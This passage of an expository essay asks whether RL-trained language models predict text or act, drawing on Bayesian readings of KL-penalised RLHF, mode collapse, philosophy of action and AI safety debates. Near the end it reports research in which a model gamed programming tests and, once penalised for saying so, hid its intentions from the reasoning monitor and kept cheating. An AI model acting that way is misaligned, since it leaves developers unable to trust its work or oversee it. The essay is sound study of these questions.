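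Behaviour that no human character would show is also awkward for this view. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that this was a failed attempt to portray a consistent Assistant, just as an author who believes that water boils at 50°C will write characters who get the boiling point wrong. That is plausible for a slip in arithmetic, but little could count against the persona model if all human-like behaviour counts as evidence for it and all strange behaviour counts as failed portrayal.

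Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. Reward training can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters to draw on, since networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human games. They expect language models to differ mainly because adapting an existing simulation of people is easier than building something new. A second possible reason is that later training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has, but the evidence for this is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original training text. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect this second reason to weaken as reward training grows. Their impression is that the persona model did not become worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when such training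 expanded greatly, but they offer no measurement of this.

### Reward with a KL penalty as a Bayesian update

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) give a mathematical argument that doesn't mention characters. They start from the usual RLHF objective and ask which model would score best on it.

Let *p0(y)* be the probability that the reference model gives to a whole response *y*, *p(y)* the probability that the new model gives it, and *r(y)* its reward. The number *b* sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Training tries to maximise the average, over the new model's responses, of

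*r(y) − b × log( p(y) / p0(y) )*

The second term is the KL penalty. It is zero if the two models agree, and its average is positive otherwise.

If training moves a little probability from one response to another, the objective changes by the difference between the two responses' values of this expression. At the best possible model no such move can help, so the expression must have the same value for every response. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for *p(y)* gives

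*p\*(y) = p0(y) × exp( r(y) / b ) / Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the same derivation in the language of constrained optimisation. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the objective equals a constant minus *b* times the KL divergence between the new model and *p\**. Maximising reward with this penalty is therefore the same task as imitating the distribution *p\**.

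Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A checker rejects the first and accepts the other two, so the rewards are 0, 1 and 1. With *b* = 1, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's probability by *e*, about 2.72, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. The results are 0.5, 0.82 and 0.54, which add up to 1.86. Dividing each by this total gives new probabilities of 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29.

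| Rewards | *b* | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 0, 1, 1 | close to 0 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0, 1, 1.1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 0, 1, 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0, 1, 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities in the light of evidence by multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by how strongly the evidence favours it, and then rescaling. Here *p0* is the prior and exp(*r*/*b*) is the strength of the evidence. The two accepted responses have equal rewards, so the evidence for each is equally strong, and the second stays one and a half times as likely as the third whatever the value of *b*.

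As *b* approaches zero, the probability of the rejected response falls to zero and the probabilities of the other two approach 0.6 and 0.4. These are the base model's probabilities conditioned on success. Sampling from the base model many times and discarding every rejected response would give the same probabilities without any training. Dymetman proves that, of all models that always succeed, this one is closest to the base model in KL divergence.

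This is the best case for the view that the model still predicts text. The outputs would have an external standard, the record of the base model's successful responses, and a model at the optimum would match it exactly. Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for what RLHF does. They argue that reward without the penalty leads to degenerate text, whereas methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. RLHF would then succeed because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward.

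### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) propose the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which holds that RLHF produces a predictive model that implements a particular conditional of the base model's distribution, rather than, for example, an agent that optimises for reward. A prompt conditions a base model on the text in the prompt. Under this hypothesis, RLHF conditions it on something less direct, such as "what follows is a helpful answer". They think a predictor would be easier to use safely than such an agent, but they call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain".

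In its favour, they cite Korbak and colleagues' result and the fact that training starts from a model they believe is a predictor. They also describe two ways training could instead produce an agent. First, to predict a helpful person, a base model needs some machinery for pursuing goals on that person's behalf. Training might keep that machinery, connect it directly to the output and discard the rest of the simulation. Second, the right conditional might be so complicated that the network could more easily encode a simple goal and the ability to work out what earns reward. Mixing in next-token training or using a KL penalty should make the first less likely, because the model then has to stay good at predicting text in general.

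Hubinger and colleagues also proposed tests. If an RLHF model is only the base model conditioned on something, some prompt should make the base model behave the same way, although that prompt may have to consist of specially trained numbers instead of words. Researchers could also check how easily further training restores the original predictions. A third test is to ask models about topics such as shutdown or acquiring resources. If an RLHF model pursued goals much more consistently than people do, that would be some evidence that it was not just predicting a person. Hubinger and colleagues admit that such a model could still be predicting an unusually single-minded character, and that a deceptive agent could pass any such test.

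They already knew that models trained with RLHF often settle on a narrow range of responses, which is known as mode collapse. This did not fit the view, because the optimum described by Korbak and colleagues does not require it. Their explanation is that the two kinds of training penalise opposite mistakes. Next-token training heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to something a person wrote, so the model spreads its probability widely. RLHF penalises a model for writing something a person would not approve of, which the model can avoid by repeating one safe kind of response.

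### What the reward is evidence of

Bayes' rule needs an event to update on. When a checker gives a yes-or-no verdict and *b* is close to zero, the event is clearly that the response passed. Hubinger and colleagues give the similar case of a reward of 1 if there is a cat in the picture and 0 otherwise. They contrast it with a reward for how beautiful people find a picture. A model trained on that reward might condition on the world being more beautiful, on this rater's taste, or on a flatterer having chosen the picture, and the reward alone doesn't determine which.

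With larger values of *b*, even a yes-or-no reward requires conditioning on an imaginary event. The result at *b* = 1 is the same as conditioning on an imaginary signal that always follows an accepted response and follows a rejected one 37 percent of the time. One can invent a suitable signal for any reward with an upper limit, but it need not correspond to anything in the world.

The mismatch is larger for a reward model. By the usual formula, a response that scores five points more than a rival has a 99.3 percent chance of being preferred, and one that scores ten points more has a 99.995 percent chance. The two scores are therefore almost equally good evidence that a judge would prefer the response. At *b* = 1, however, the optimum multiplies the probability of the higher-scoring response by an extra factor of *e*⁵, or about 148. Similarly, raising the reward of the third response in the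 table from 1 to 1.1 hardly matters at *b* = 1, but at *b* = 0.01 it makes that response about 15,000 times as likely as the second.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest fixing this by using the logarithm of a probability as the reward. Suppose a judge estimates that the three responses have probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 of being helpful. If the rewards are the logarithms of these estimates and *b* = 1, the optimum gives the responses probabilities of 0.12, 0.44 and 0.44. Bayes' rule gives the same result for the base model conditioned on helpfulness, if the judge's estimates are right. A developer can therefore design a reward for which the Bayesian reading is literally true, but ordinary reward scores do not have this property.

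The formula alone also gives limited support to this view, because it fits any trained model that gives every response some probability, however the model was produced. If the reward for each response is defined as *b* times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, the model is the exact optimum for that reward. Every such model therefore counts as the base model "updated on evidence", including one trained to insult its users. This description is informative only if one can specify the evidence without looking at the trained model.

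### Training without the penalty

If *b* is zero, the prior drops out of the objective and only the reward remains. Korbak and colleagues list studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward alone made text less fluent or less varied. When several responses share the highest reward, as in the example with a checker, the objective does not favour the base model's 60 to 40 split over any other.

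Many developers of RLVR weaken or drop the penalty. Dymetman cites work from 2025 that recommends removing it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. However, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes KL penalties as widely used, but finds little agreement among the recipes of leading open models, even on which objective to optimise. Some recipes, including DeepSeek's, keep a penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained.

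The success of training without a penalty weakens one of Korbak and colleagues' arguments. In 2022 they could say that maximising reward without a penalty led to degenerate text. If recipes without one now improve reasoning, staying close to the base model cannot fully explain why reward training works. Their concern about the loss of variety still seems justified, however. Dymetman notes that RLVR often makes a model more likely to succeed at its first attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts, sometimes less likely than the base model. A model at the Bayesian optimum could not show this pattern, because the optimum raises the chance of success on every question the base model gets right only some of the time.

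Researchers disagree about how much a penalty helps. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward. The penalty only opposes that goal, and developers must balance the two carefully. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the model's probability of that outcome, which is also how reward training becomes next-token training when the reward goes to the target token. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that the penalty in GRPO does not stop a model from settling on one kind of high-reward response. With equal rewards, the exact optimum keeps the 60 to 40 division, so this claim could be true only of the training process, which may never reach that optimum.

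### Between the base model and the optimum

One reason training may miss the optimum is that the network cannot represent it. In the earlier example, the model cannot tell apart 100 questions, of which 70 have the answer A and 30 have the answer B. The base model conditioned on success would answer A to those 70 and B to the rest, but the trained model has to use the same probabilities for all 100. If it starts at 70 percent for A, the best probability of A is about 78 percent at *b* = 1 and 99 percent at *b* = 0.1. Reducing the penalty therefore pushes the model toward answering A every time, whereas it would bring a model that could tell the questions apart closer to the conditioned base model.

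Dymetman demonstrates the same problem in an experiment small enough to calculate exactly. Each text was three tokens long, with a vocabulary of 0, 1 and 2, so there were 27 possible texts. The checker accepted the nine whose first and last tokens matched. The trained model was deliberately too simple for the task, because its last token could depend only on the middle one. With the penalty in place throughout, the model wrote 000, 111 or 222 in 97 percent of cases at *b* = 0.2, and 000 alone in 97 percent of cases at *b* = 0.1. It almost never wrote the other six accepted texts, to which the base model conditioned on success would have given about 49 percent.

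Dymetman's general explanation is that a network can easily learn to write one correct response, because it only has to raise the probability of one token at each position. To reproduce the base model's mixture of all correct responses, it has to coordinate probabilities at every point where those responses diverge. When *b* is small, any gain in the success rate outweighs the loss of variety. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem, and real language models are far more flexible than the one in the experiment. But collapse also occurred at small *b* in a model that could represent the right mixture, because of the path training took.

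Huang and colleagues study that route using response coverage, a measure that depends on how often a model writes a response with the highest possible reward. They prove that the simplest policy gradient can make such responses vanishingly rare even while the average reward rises, and they call this coverage collapse.

An invented example shows how this can begin. Suppose a model gives a bad response, a good one and the best one probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 0.9 and 1. The average reward is 0.73. The average push on each response's score is its probability times its advantage, or about −0.15, +0.12 and +0.03. The good response gets a much larger push than the best one because the model writes it more often. If a step added these numbers to the scores, the average reward would rise to about 0.76, but the probability of the best response would fall from 0.100 to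 0.097, leaving training less able to reinforce it.

Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the base model writes a best response at least one time in six. Training then makes that response exponentially rare before the model can get close to the maximum reward, and recovering takes exponentially many steps. This happens even when exact averages replace samples, and no KL penalty prevents it, whatever its strength. A penalty weak enough to allow a large improvement has no noticeable effect until the best response has almost disappeared.

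The Bayesian optimum never makes the best response less likely than it was in the base model. For a long stretch of training, the model in the theorem is therefore not even roughly the base model updated on its reward, and a developer might well stop during that stretch. The theorem concerns a specially built case with a single prompt, so it shows that such a collapse is possible but not how common it is. Huang and colleagues expect it to persist in the more complicated conditions of real training.

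### Replies on behalf of the predictor

Hubinger and colleagues reply that a model trained without an explicit penalty for moving away from its starting point can still stay close to it, because developers stop training early or because PPO limits the size of each update. They cite a study by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty brought no more true reward than stopping at the same distance from the original model. They concede that the proof by Korbak and colleagues does not cover these substitutes. A model can also be close to a base model without being any natural conditional of it, so this reply is better support for the trained model's resemblance to the base model than for the Bayesian reading.

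The work on coverage collapse contains a better reply. Huang and colleagues show that developers can avoid the collapse by repeatedly resetting the reference model to the latest version. A strong penalty then limits each round to a small improvement. If every round reached its optimum exactly, the model after *t* rounds would be the base model multiplied by exp(*t* × *r*/*b*), again rescaled, so it would have the Bayesian form after every round. In the table, two rounds at *b* = 1 give the same result as one at *b* = 0.5. For stylised versions of PPO and GRPO with resets, they also prove that approximate optimisation is enough to ensure the model can still produce the best responses.

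The formula still holds with the resets, but it is harder to interpret as an update on evidence, because the procedure counts the same reward again in every round. Someone who hears a witness's report should count it only once. The repetition is harmless with a yes-or-no reward, since it only brings the model closer to the base model conditioned on success. But when the rewards are a reward model's scores, it turns small differences in approval into near certainty. After 100 rounds at *b* = 1, a difference of 0.1 in reward has the effect shown in the last row of the table, where one response has nearly all the probability.

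A defender of the persona model can also accept the collapse in the range of outputs and deny that it matters. A good predictor of a consistent expert would expect nearly the same answer every time, so a narrow range of outputs could be a confident prediction about a consistent character. This defence is coherent, but it needs a limit on which characters are allowed, because otherwise any behaviour is a correct prediction of a character who behaves that way. One possible limit is that the characters must resemble those in the original training text. The persona model can then be used to forecast behaviour in situations that the training did not cover, as with the bird names and the number of states, and these forecasts can fail. Such forecasts would be more informative for models that have had more reward training, but the experiments on narrow training have mostly tested them on models that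 still learned from target tokens.

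## The view that its outputs are actions

On this view, reinforcement learning turns a language model's tokens into actions, which are explained by what they lead to. It rivals the persona model, which treats a reply as the continuation of a text about an assistant. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* accepts the term for base models but argues that after reinforcement learning "there's no meaningful sense that it's trying to 'predict' any specific token". On its account, the model instead makes choices that lead to good outcomes overall, and it still produces one token at a time only because writing is sequential, just as people have to say the beginning of a sentence before the end.

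The word "action" can be used as loosely as "prediction" in the output sense. In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. A base model is also a policy by this definition, because it turns text into probabilities for the next token. Defenders of the action view make the stronger claim that training selected the tokens for their results.

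When a language model learns from a proof checker, the best way for it to begin a proof depends on what it can do afterwards, which is normal for an action but would be strange for a prediction of other people's proofs. Suppose 60 percent of published proofs of a certain kind use induction and 40 percent argue by contradiction. A model finishes 20 percent of the induction proofs it begins and 50 percent of the proofs by contradiction. If it only had to predict the published proofs, it should begin with induction 60 percent of the time, and it would succeed in 32 percent of its attempts. If it learns from a proof checker, it will move towards contradiction, which succeeds 50 percent of the time. If the model later learned to finish 80 percent of its induction proofs, induction would become the better opening, even though the published proofs had not changed.

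Evidence that a model plans ahead does not show whether its outputs are predictions or actions. *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* imagines a spy who has to drive through a foreign city without attracting attention. Making U-turns as rarely as other drivers do is not enough, because other drivers are going somewhere, so the spy needs a map and a believable route. The essay also cites Anthropic's research on a model writing rhyming verse. The model represents possible rhymes before it reaches the end of the line, and researchers could change what it wrote by altering that representation. This is good evidence against the idea that a model considers only one word at a time. But the spy is imitating other drivers, and a good predictor of journeys or poems would also have to plan.

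The action view is most plausible for larger units of output. In the driving example, a driver chooses a route, and most of the turns follow from it. RLVR similarly rewards whole responses. It is much more natural to say that a model chose to check its answer by a second method than that it chose a comma, even though the training update treats the comma like any other token.

One reader of the essay replied that people who call these models next-token predictors know about reinforcement learning, and use the phrase to explain weaknesses such as abilities that depend heavily on the available training data. That may explain where some weaknesses come from, but it doesn't settle whether the outputs are predictions, because what a model learned by predicting text can serve another purpose.

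### Sutton on goals and ground truth

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, distinguishes more sharply between predicting and acting. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argues that language models have no standard for what is right to say, because in ordinary use a model replies to someone and then receives no information about what it should have said. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that earns reward, so a learner can use the reward to check its estimate of which action is right.

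Patel suggests that next-token training could give a model a good starting point, or prior, for learning from experience. The model would already get some answers right, and training with reward could build on those. Sutton rejects this. He argues that a prior is an initial belief about some truth, and that the language model framework does not define a truth for the belief to be about.

Next-token training has a ground truth, which is the target token. Sutton objects that this token shows only what a person wrote, and that nothing like it is available when the model is in use. He argues that a model of the world would predict what will happen, whereas a language model predicts what a person would say. Patel replies that a language model could hardly predict so much human writing without having a model of the world. The two kinds of prediction often agree, since people often write accurately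 about what happens. They differ where people are commonly wrong, because a good predictor of text should repeat the mistake.

Patel then asks whether next-token prediction is exactly what Sutton wants, since the model guesses what comes next and adjusts when it is wrong. Sutton answers that "the next token is what they should say", not what the world will give them in response. He says a real prediction would be about the other person's reply, and an unexpected reply would change the model. Patel points out that one can ask a model what a user is likely to say next. Sutton agrees that the model will answer but denies that its answer is a prediction "in the substantive sense", because the model will not adjust if the answer turns out wrong.

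This requirement seems too strict as a definition of prediction, because a system can make a prediction without learning from the result. A printed weather forecast is a prediction even though it does not change when it rains. Patel also describes models that start on a mathematics problem, detect that the approach is wrong and begin again, so they can adjust somewhat within a single text even though their weights stay fixed. Sutton has still identified a real limit on how these models learn.

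Distinguishing a model's own words from the world's response is more useful. When Patel proposes next-token prediction as the model's goal, Sutton replies that it isn't a goal, because predicting the tokens that arrive doesn't change them or anything else in the world. This is close to the independence that the scored sense of prediction requires. But in a conversation, the model produces the tokens itself. By this standard, even a base model acts when it writes a reply, though it has no goal that would make one reply better than another.

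Reward training supplies such a standard. Patel mentions the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Sutton concedes that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof. Sutton doesn't extend this to the physical world, where a learner has to discover the consequences of its actions and cannot calculate them from assumptions. The concession covers much of RLVR, which relies heavily on mathematics problems. Programming seems to fall between mathematics and the physical world, because running a program produces a result that the model did not write, but the result occurs inside a computer.

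Sutton proposes an agent that keeps learning from a continuous stream of sensations, actions and rewards. Its knowledge would consist of claims about that stream, such as what will follow a certain action, and it could test each claim by observing what happens. The agent would both act and predict, and its actions would be clearly distinguishable from its predictions. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents of this kind, and that he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

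### The shopper and the detective

Philosophers studied the difference between acting and predicting long before language models existed. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, summarises an example from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper fills a basket from a shopping list while a detective follows and lists what goes into it. The two lists may be identical. If both include butter but the basket contains margarine, the shopper has made a mistake in acting and should change the contents of the basket, whereas the detective has made a mistake in recording and should change the list. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit".

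In next-token training, the model's probabilities are like the detective's list. They have to fit a text that already exists, so if the text continues with a token to which the model gave a low probability, the mistake is in the probabilities. In reward training, there is no existing text to match. The results of the model's writing have to meet a standard, and a failed test means that the model produced the wrong thing. The comparison is not perfect, because both kinds of training respond to a mistake by changing the network.

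The direction of fit also depends on how people use an output. If someone gives a base model the first half of a real speech, they can compare its next token with the rest of the speech and call it a wrong prediction if the two differ. If the same model writes a speech for tomorrow's wedding, there is no existing text to compare it with, so a tasteless joke would be a fault in the speech rather than a wrong prediction. The network could give identical probabilities in both cases, just as the shopper and the detective can hold identical lists.

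Anscombe connected intentional action with the question "Why?". Suppose a model writes "Assume the opposite". If asked why, one might answer that this begins a proof by contradiction, and if asked why again, that the proof will establish the theorem. Thompson explains that an agent reasons in the reverse order, from the theorem back to the opening words. This pattern fits a model whose training selected openings that led to finished proofs, but it also fits a predictor imitating a mathematician, and then the purposes belong to the imagined mathematician. Anscombe's question therefore helps explain what it would mean for the words to be an action, but having answers to it doesn't prove that they are one.

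Another possible way to distinguish predictions from intentions is by whether they rest on evidence or on reasons for acting. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* notes that Anscombe considered this contrast but, at that stage of the book, seems not to think it can explain the difference. The test would also be hard to apply to a language model, because the same fact in a prompt, such as that a user is a beginner, can be both evidence about how such a text would continue and a reason to give a simpler answer.

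### Predicting a choice while making it

If a model's tokens are choices, its probabilities might still be predictions of what it is about to choose. Philosophers disagree about whether even a person can predict a choice while making it. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defend the thesis that "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi distinguishes a weak version, that people who are deciding must regard every option as a serious possibility, from a strong version, that they should assign no probabilities to their options.

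Levi's main argument is about betting. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and can buy a bet that pays £10 if they choose tea. They can buy the bet at any price below £10, choose tea and make a profit, so the fair price is £10. If a fair price measures a person's probability, they must be certain that they will choose tea. But then coffee is no longer a serious possibility, and they have nothing left to decide. The same would happen in every decision, so principles of rational choice would never rule out an option that was still open.

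Levi avoids this result by giving up the probabilities. A person can estimate what they will do while deciding what they should do without contradicting themselves, but Levi calls such an estimate "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". Spohn similarly argues that the probability of an option plays no useful part in choosing it.

Wlodek Rabinowicz criticises these arguments in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002). One objection, which Levi quotes, is that people may doubt whether they would go through with the choice after buying the bet. They might gladly buy the bet and choose tea as a package, but that doesn't show what they would pay for the bet alone. Levi replies that someone who is really deciding controls the package, so they cannot doubt that they will follow through. A person who has doubts is instead predicting their own behaviour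 from the outside, which nobody disputes they can do.

Alan Hájek rejects the thesis altogether in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), and *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) lists the decision theorist James Joyce as also rejecting it. Hájek argues that if the thesis were true, every decision would give rise to statements to which no one could rationally assign a probability, which would threaten standard parts of probability theory and decision theory. Hájek also suggests many uses for probabilities of such statements. In a commentary, Vavova reports his further complaint that the thesis has absurd consequences.

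Everyday cases seem to favour Hájek. Someone who nearly always orders fish can order white wine before opening the menu and still consider the lamb. Levi could answer that they were predicting when they ordered the wine and deciding when they read the menu. That answer is consistent, but it makes his thesis much narrower, because a person can switch between predicting and deciding within seconds.

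The thesis restricts only the agent making the decision, so an engineer could still treat a language model's token probabilities as a forecast of what the software will sample. Levi's bet does point to a practical problem. If developers rewarded a model for correctly predicting its own answers, it could earn the reward by giving whichever answer it had predicted. Reward-trained models do predict their own text well, but this would not by itself show that a model had predicted anything beyond its own control.

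The American philosopher David Velleman holds that an intention is a self-fulfilling belief about what one will do, so one state can be both a choice and a prediction. Someone who intends to catch the six o'clock train expects to be on it, and this expectation helps to get them there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two other forms of intention, the purpose with which someone acts and intentional action, but Velleman's account is easiest to see with plans for the future.

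A chatbot's written plans can work in this way. If a model writes "I will check this with a second method", the sentence makes the check more likely, because the model's later output depends on the text so far. The sentence is a prediction in the belief sense, and it can be wrong, since the model may answer without checking. A probability of 0.8 for the next token also produces the result it describes, but it can't be wrong about the sampling, and it is unclear whether it expresses any belief. Velleman's account therefore applies better to what a model writes about its future behaviour than to its token probabilities. The account doesn't make either one a prediction in the scored sense, because the model influences the outcome.

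### Why a model's own words are poor evidence

A system that treats its actions as predictions can also reach false conclusions about the world. Pedro Ortega and colleagues describe this problem in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021). It arises when a model learns from the behaviour of people who know something it does not.

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in a left or a right box. Experts can see where it is, and they open the correct box 90 percent of the time. A model learns to predict written records of what the experts did and what they found. It can't see the prize, so at the start of a new record it correctly gives each box 50 percent. The software then samples "left".

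In the records, a prize followed the word "left" 90 percent of the time, so the model now gives a probability of 0.9 to finding one. For an expert's choice this would be right, because the expert had looked:

*(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9*

But the model's choice was in effect a coin toss, and the real chance is still 0.5. Each step was a sound prediction of the records. The mistake was to treat a word the model had produced as though an expert had produced it.

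Ortega and colleagues call such errors delusions. Their solution comes from the theory of causation, which distinguishes between observing an action and intervening to take it. An observed action is evidence about its causes, including what the person who took it knew. When a system acts, it should update its beliefs about the action's effects but not about its causes. In the example, the model should update on what it finds after opening the box but not on having opened it. They also show that a system can learn this distinction if its training includes corrections to what it would have done, as well as recordings of what an expert did.

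A similar problem can occur in ordinary text. People who state obscure facts confidently have usually looked them up. If a model guesses a date and then treats the guess as if it came from someone who knew, it may continue with equally confident details. Rewarding correct answers could discourage this, because the model would learn from the results of its own guesses.

This argument gives the action view limited support. It shows that a system should treat its own words differently from words it reads, even if it is a base model with no reward training. Next-token training on other people's text doesn't teach this difference, because none of the tokens are the model's own. But the argument is about how a system should reason, and one would have to test whether a particular reward-trained model has learned to reason that way.

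### What "chosen to maximise a reward" means

Defenders of the action view sometimes say that a reward-trained model chooses its tokens to maximise its reward. This could mean either that training favoured tokens that earned reward or that the model aims for reward. The training procedure guarantees at most the first.

In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues against assuming that a model trained with reward will seek reward. Reward is a number that the training procedure uses to change the network. Training strengthens the internal processes that led to rewarded responses, whether or not those processes have anything to do with reward. A model rewarded for correct sums may simply become better at carrying digits. It doesn't need to represent the reward, and in ordinary training the reward doesn't appear in the text it reads.

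Turner's point is about what follows from the training method, so some models may still come to aim at reward, for example because thinking about the grader turns out to be an effective way to earn it. The point also doesn't make the outputs any less like actions, since a person can act for many reasons other than the one a teacher praised them for.

Scott Alexander makes a related argument about levels of explanation in the Astral Codex Ten post that compares next-token training with evolution. His example is a monk who takes a vow of celibacy. Evolution shaped the monk's brain for reproduction, but the monk uses that brain to decide not to reproduce.

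For language models, Alexander cites Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts line breaks. This is a next-token prediction task, because a line break is a token. The model has to track how many characters it has written on the current line. It represents this count as a position along a twisted curve in six dimensions and compares it with other quantities by rotating such curves. Training that scored only the next token therefore produced a method for measuring lines that looks nothing like a table of which tokens usually follow which.

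Alexander uses this argument to defend language models against the charge that they only predict tokens, but it applies equally to the claim that they only pursue reward. In both cases, the training criterion explains why a network developed certain internal processes but does not describe those processes. The argument is limited, because a criterion can still appear in the thinking it produces, as it does when some people think about having children.

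Reasoning models sometimes do mention grading in their written reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, studied a model as it learned to solve programming tasks by reinforcement learning. In some cases the model's reasoning openly discussed how to make the tests pass without doing the task properly, and the model then did so. When the researchers also penalised such reasoning, the model learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

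These results are hard to reconcile with the view that models never represent the standard that scores them, but they don't prove that reward is the model's general aim. Tests are part of a programmer's work, and trying to make them pass could be a narrow habit that training reinforced. A model that pursued reward itself should do so across very different tasks, including those where the source of reward changed. The penalty experiment also shows that a model can learn to leave out reasoning about reward, so its absence is harder to interpret. The examples are still fairly strong evidence that outputs are actions, because the model wrote programs whose form made sense only given their effect on the tests.

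### What is at stake for safety

A system that only predicts has no obvious reason to resist being switched off, so some safety researchers hope to keep advanced AI closer to prediction. One version of this idea is goal agnosticism. *FAQ* is a forum post explaining the term, and in the discussion below it, its author defines a goal-agnostic system as one that nobody could describe as having unconditional preferences about the state of the outside world.

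The author distinguishes a system that performs Bayesian inference from one that wants to perform it. A system that wanted to might gather more computers to do more inference, which a system that merely performs inference has no reason to do. The definition also separates a predictor from the characters it can simulate. If someone prompts a goal-agnostic predictor to continue the words of a ruthless businessman, the simulated businessman has goals even though the predictor has none.

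People could still misuse such a system, deliberately or by accident, and the author regards misuse as an extreme danger. One commenter added that a powerful system with no wishes of its own might cause irreversible harm because it had no reason to check the consequences carefully. The author agreed and counted this as accidental misuse by the people who set it to work.

The comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* include an early 2023 exchange about whether reward training destroys goal agnosticism. The post's author, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, doubted that RLHF is less safe than imitating people or conditioning a predictor if the resulting models are equally useful. The author also called the question complicated and said it needed experiments.

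A supporter of goal agnosticism answered that fine-tuning biases a model's predictions. If that bias amounts to an agent with harmful goals, then "the model itself is fighting you". A predictor conditioned only with a prompt may describe a harmful agent, but its predictions remain unbiased. A second commenter denied that fine-tuned models predict tokens at all. On this view, the number a model assigns to a token reflects how good a continuation it is by some opaque standard, rather than how probable it is. The commenter added that people know exactly what a base model optimises but not what a model like ChatGPT optimises.

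A third participant replied that this confuses what a model was optimised for with what the model itself is optimising. People know that one model was optimised for log loss and the other for reward, but "you don't know what either model is optimizing". Turner and Alexander make the same distinction. A low log loss doesn't prove that a network's goal is to predict, just as a high reward doesn't prove that its goal is reward.

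The supporter of goal agnosticism responded with a thought experiment about two models that always give the same outputs. Developers train the first with a reward from probes, which are tools that estimate from a network's internal activity whether it is being truthful. They train the second only to copy the first model's outputs. The supporter would expect the probes to rate the first model as more truthful, because only its training changed its internal activity to raise that rating. Two networks with identical outputs could therefore differ in how easy they are to inspect.

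The thought experiment gives good reason to think that the training method matters as well as the behaviour, but it also reveals a weakness in the case for prediction. The copying model is a predictor in the scored sense, since it trains on outputs that already exist. If the model it copies deceives people, the copy will deceive them in the same way, though users might find it easier to inspect.

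The supporter trusts predictors mainly because they are calibrated. If a predictor shifted its probabilities to serve some goal, its predictions would become less accurate, and training on log loss would correct them. The supporter allows for exceptions in which a network influences its own training. Another limitation is that log loss corrects errors only on the training text, so it gives no direct assurance about prompts unlike that text.

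The reply about optimisation is right about what people know of a network's inner aims, but the two kinds of training still differ in what people can test. Anyone can test a predictor's probabilities against fresh text that someone else wrote. They can also measure the reward that a reward-trained model's responses receive, but its token probabilities have no corresponding target. A hidden goal that changed a model's token probabilities would therefore be easier to notice in a predictor, at least on text where the correct frequencies are known.

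Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants to build a system around this advantage. He and his colleagues describe the system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would generate theories that explain observed data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would not be trained to achieve goals in the world. Scientists could use it in research. It could also serve as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

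Scientist AI would separate predictions from actions more strictly than a chatbot does, but its answers would still have effects, as actions do, once people used them. A published forecast that a bank will fail can lead customers to withdraw their money and so cause the failure. If developers scored the system on whether its published forecasts came true, they would reward it for influencing people. They can avoid this by training it on outcomes that its answers could not have affected. When the guardrail blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have caused harm, which makes the most important forecasts the hardest to score.

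## The view that it predicts reward or approval

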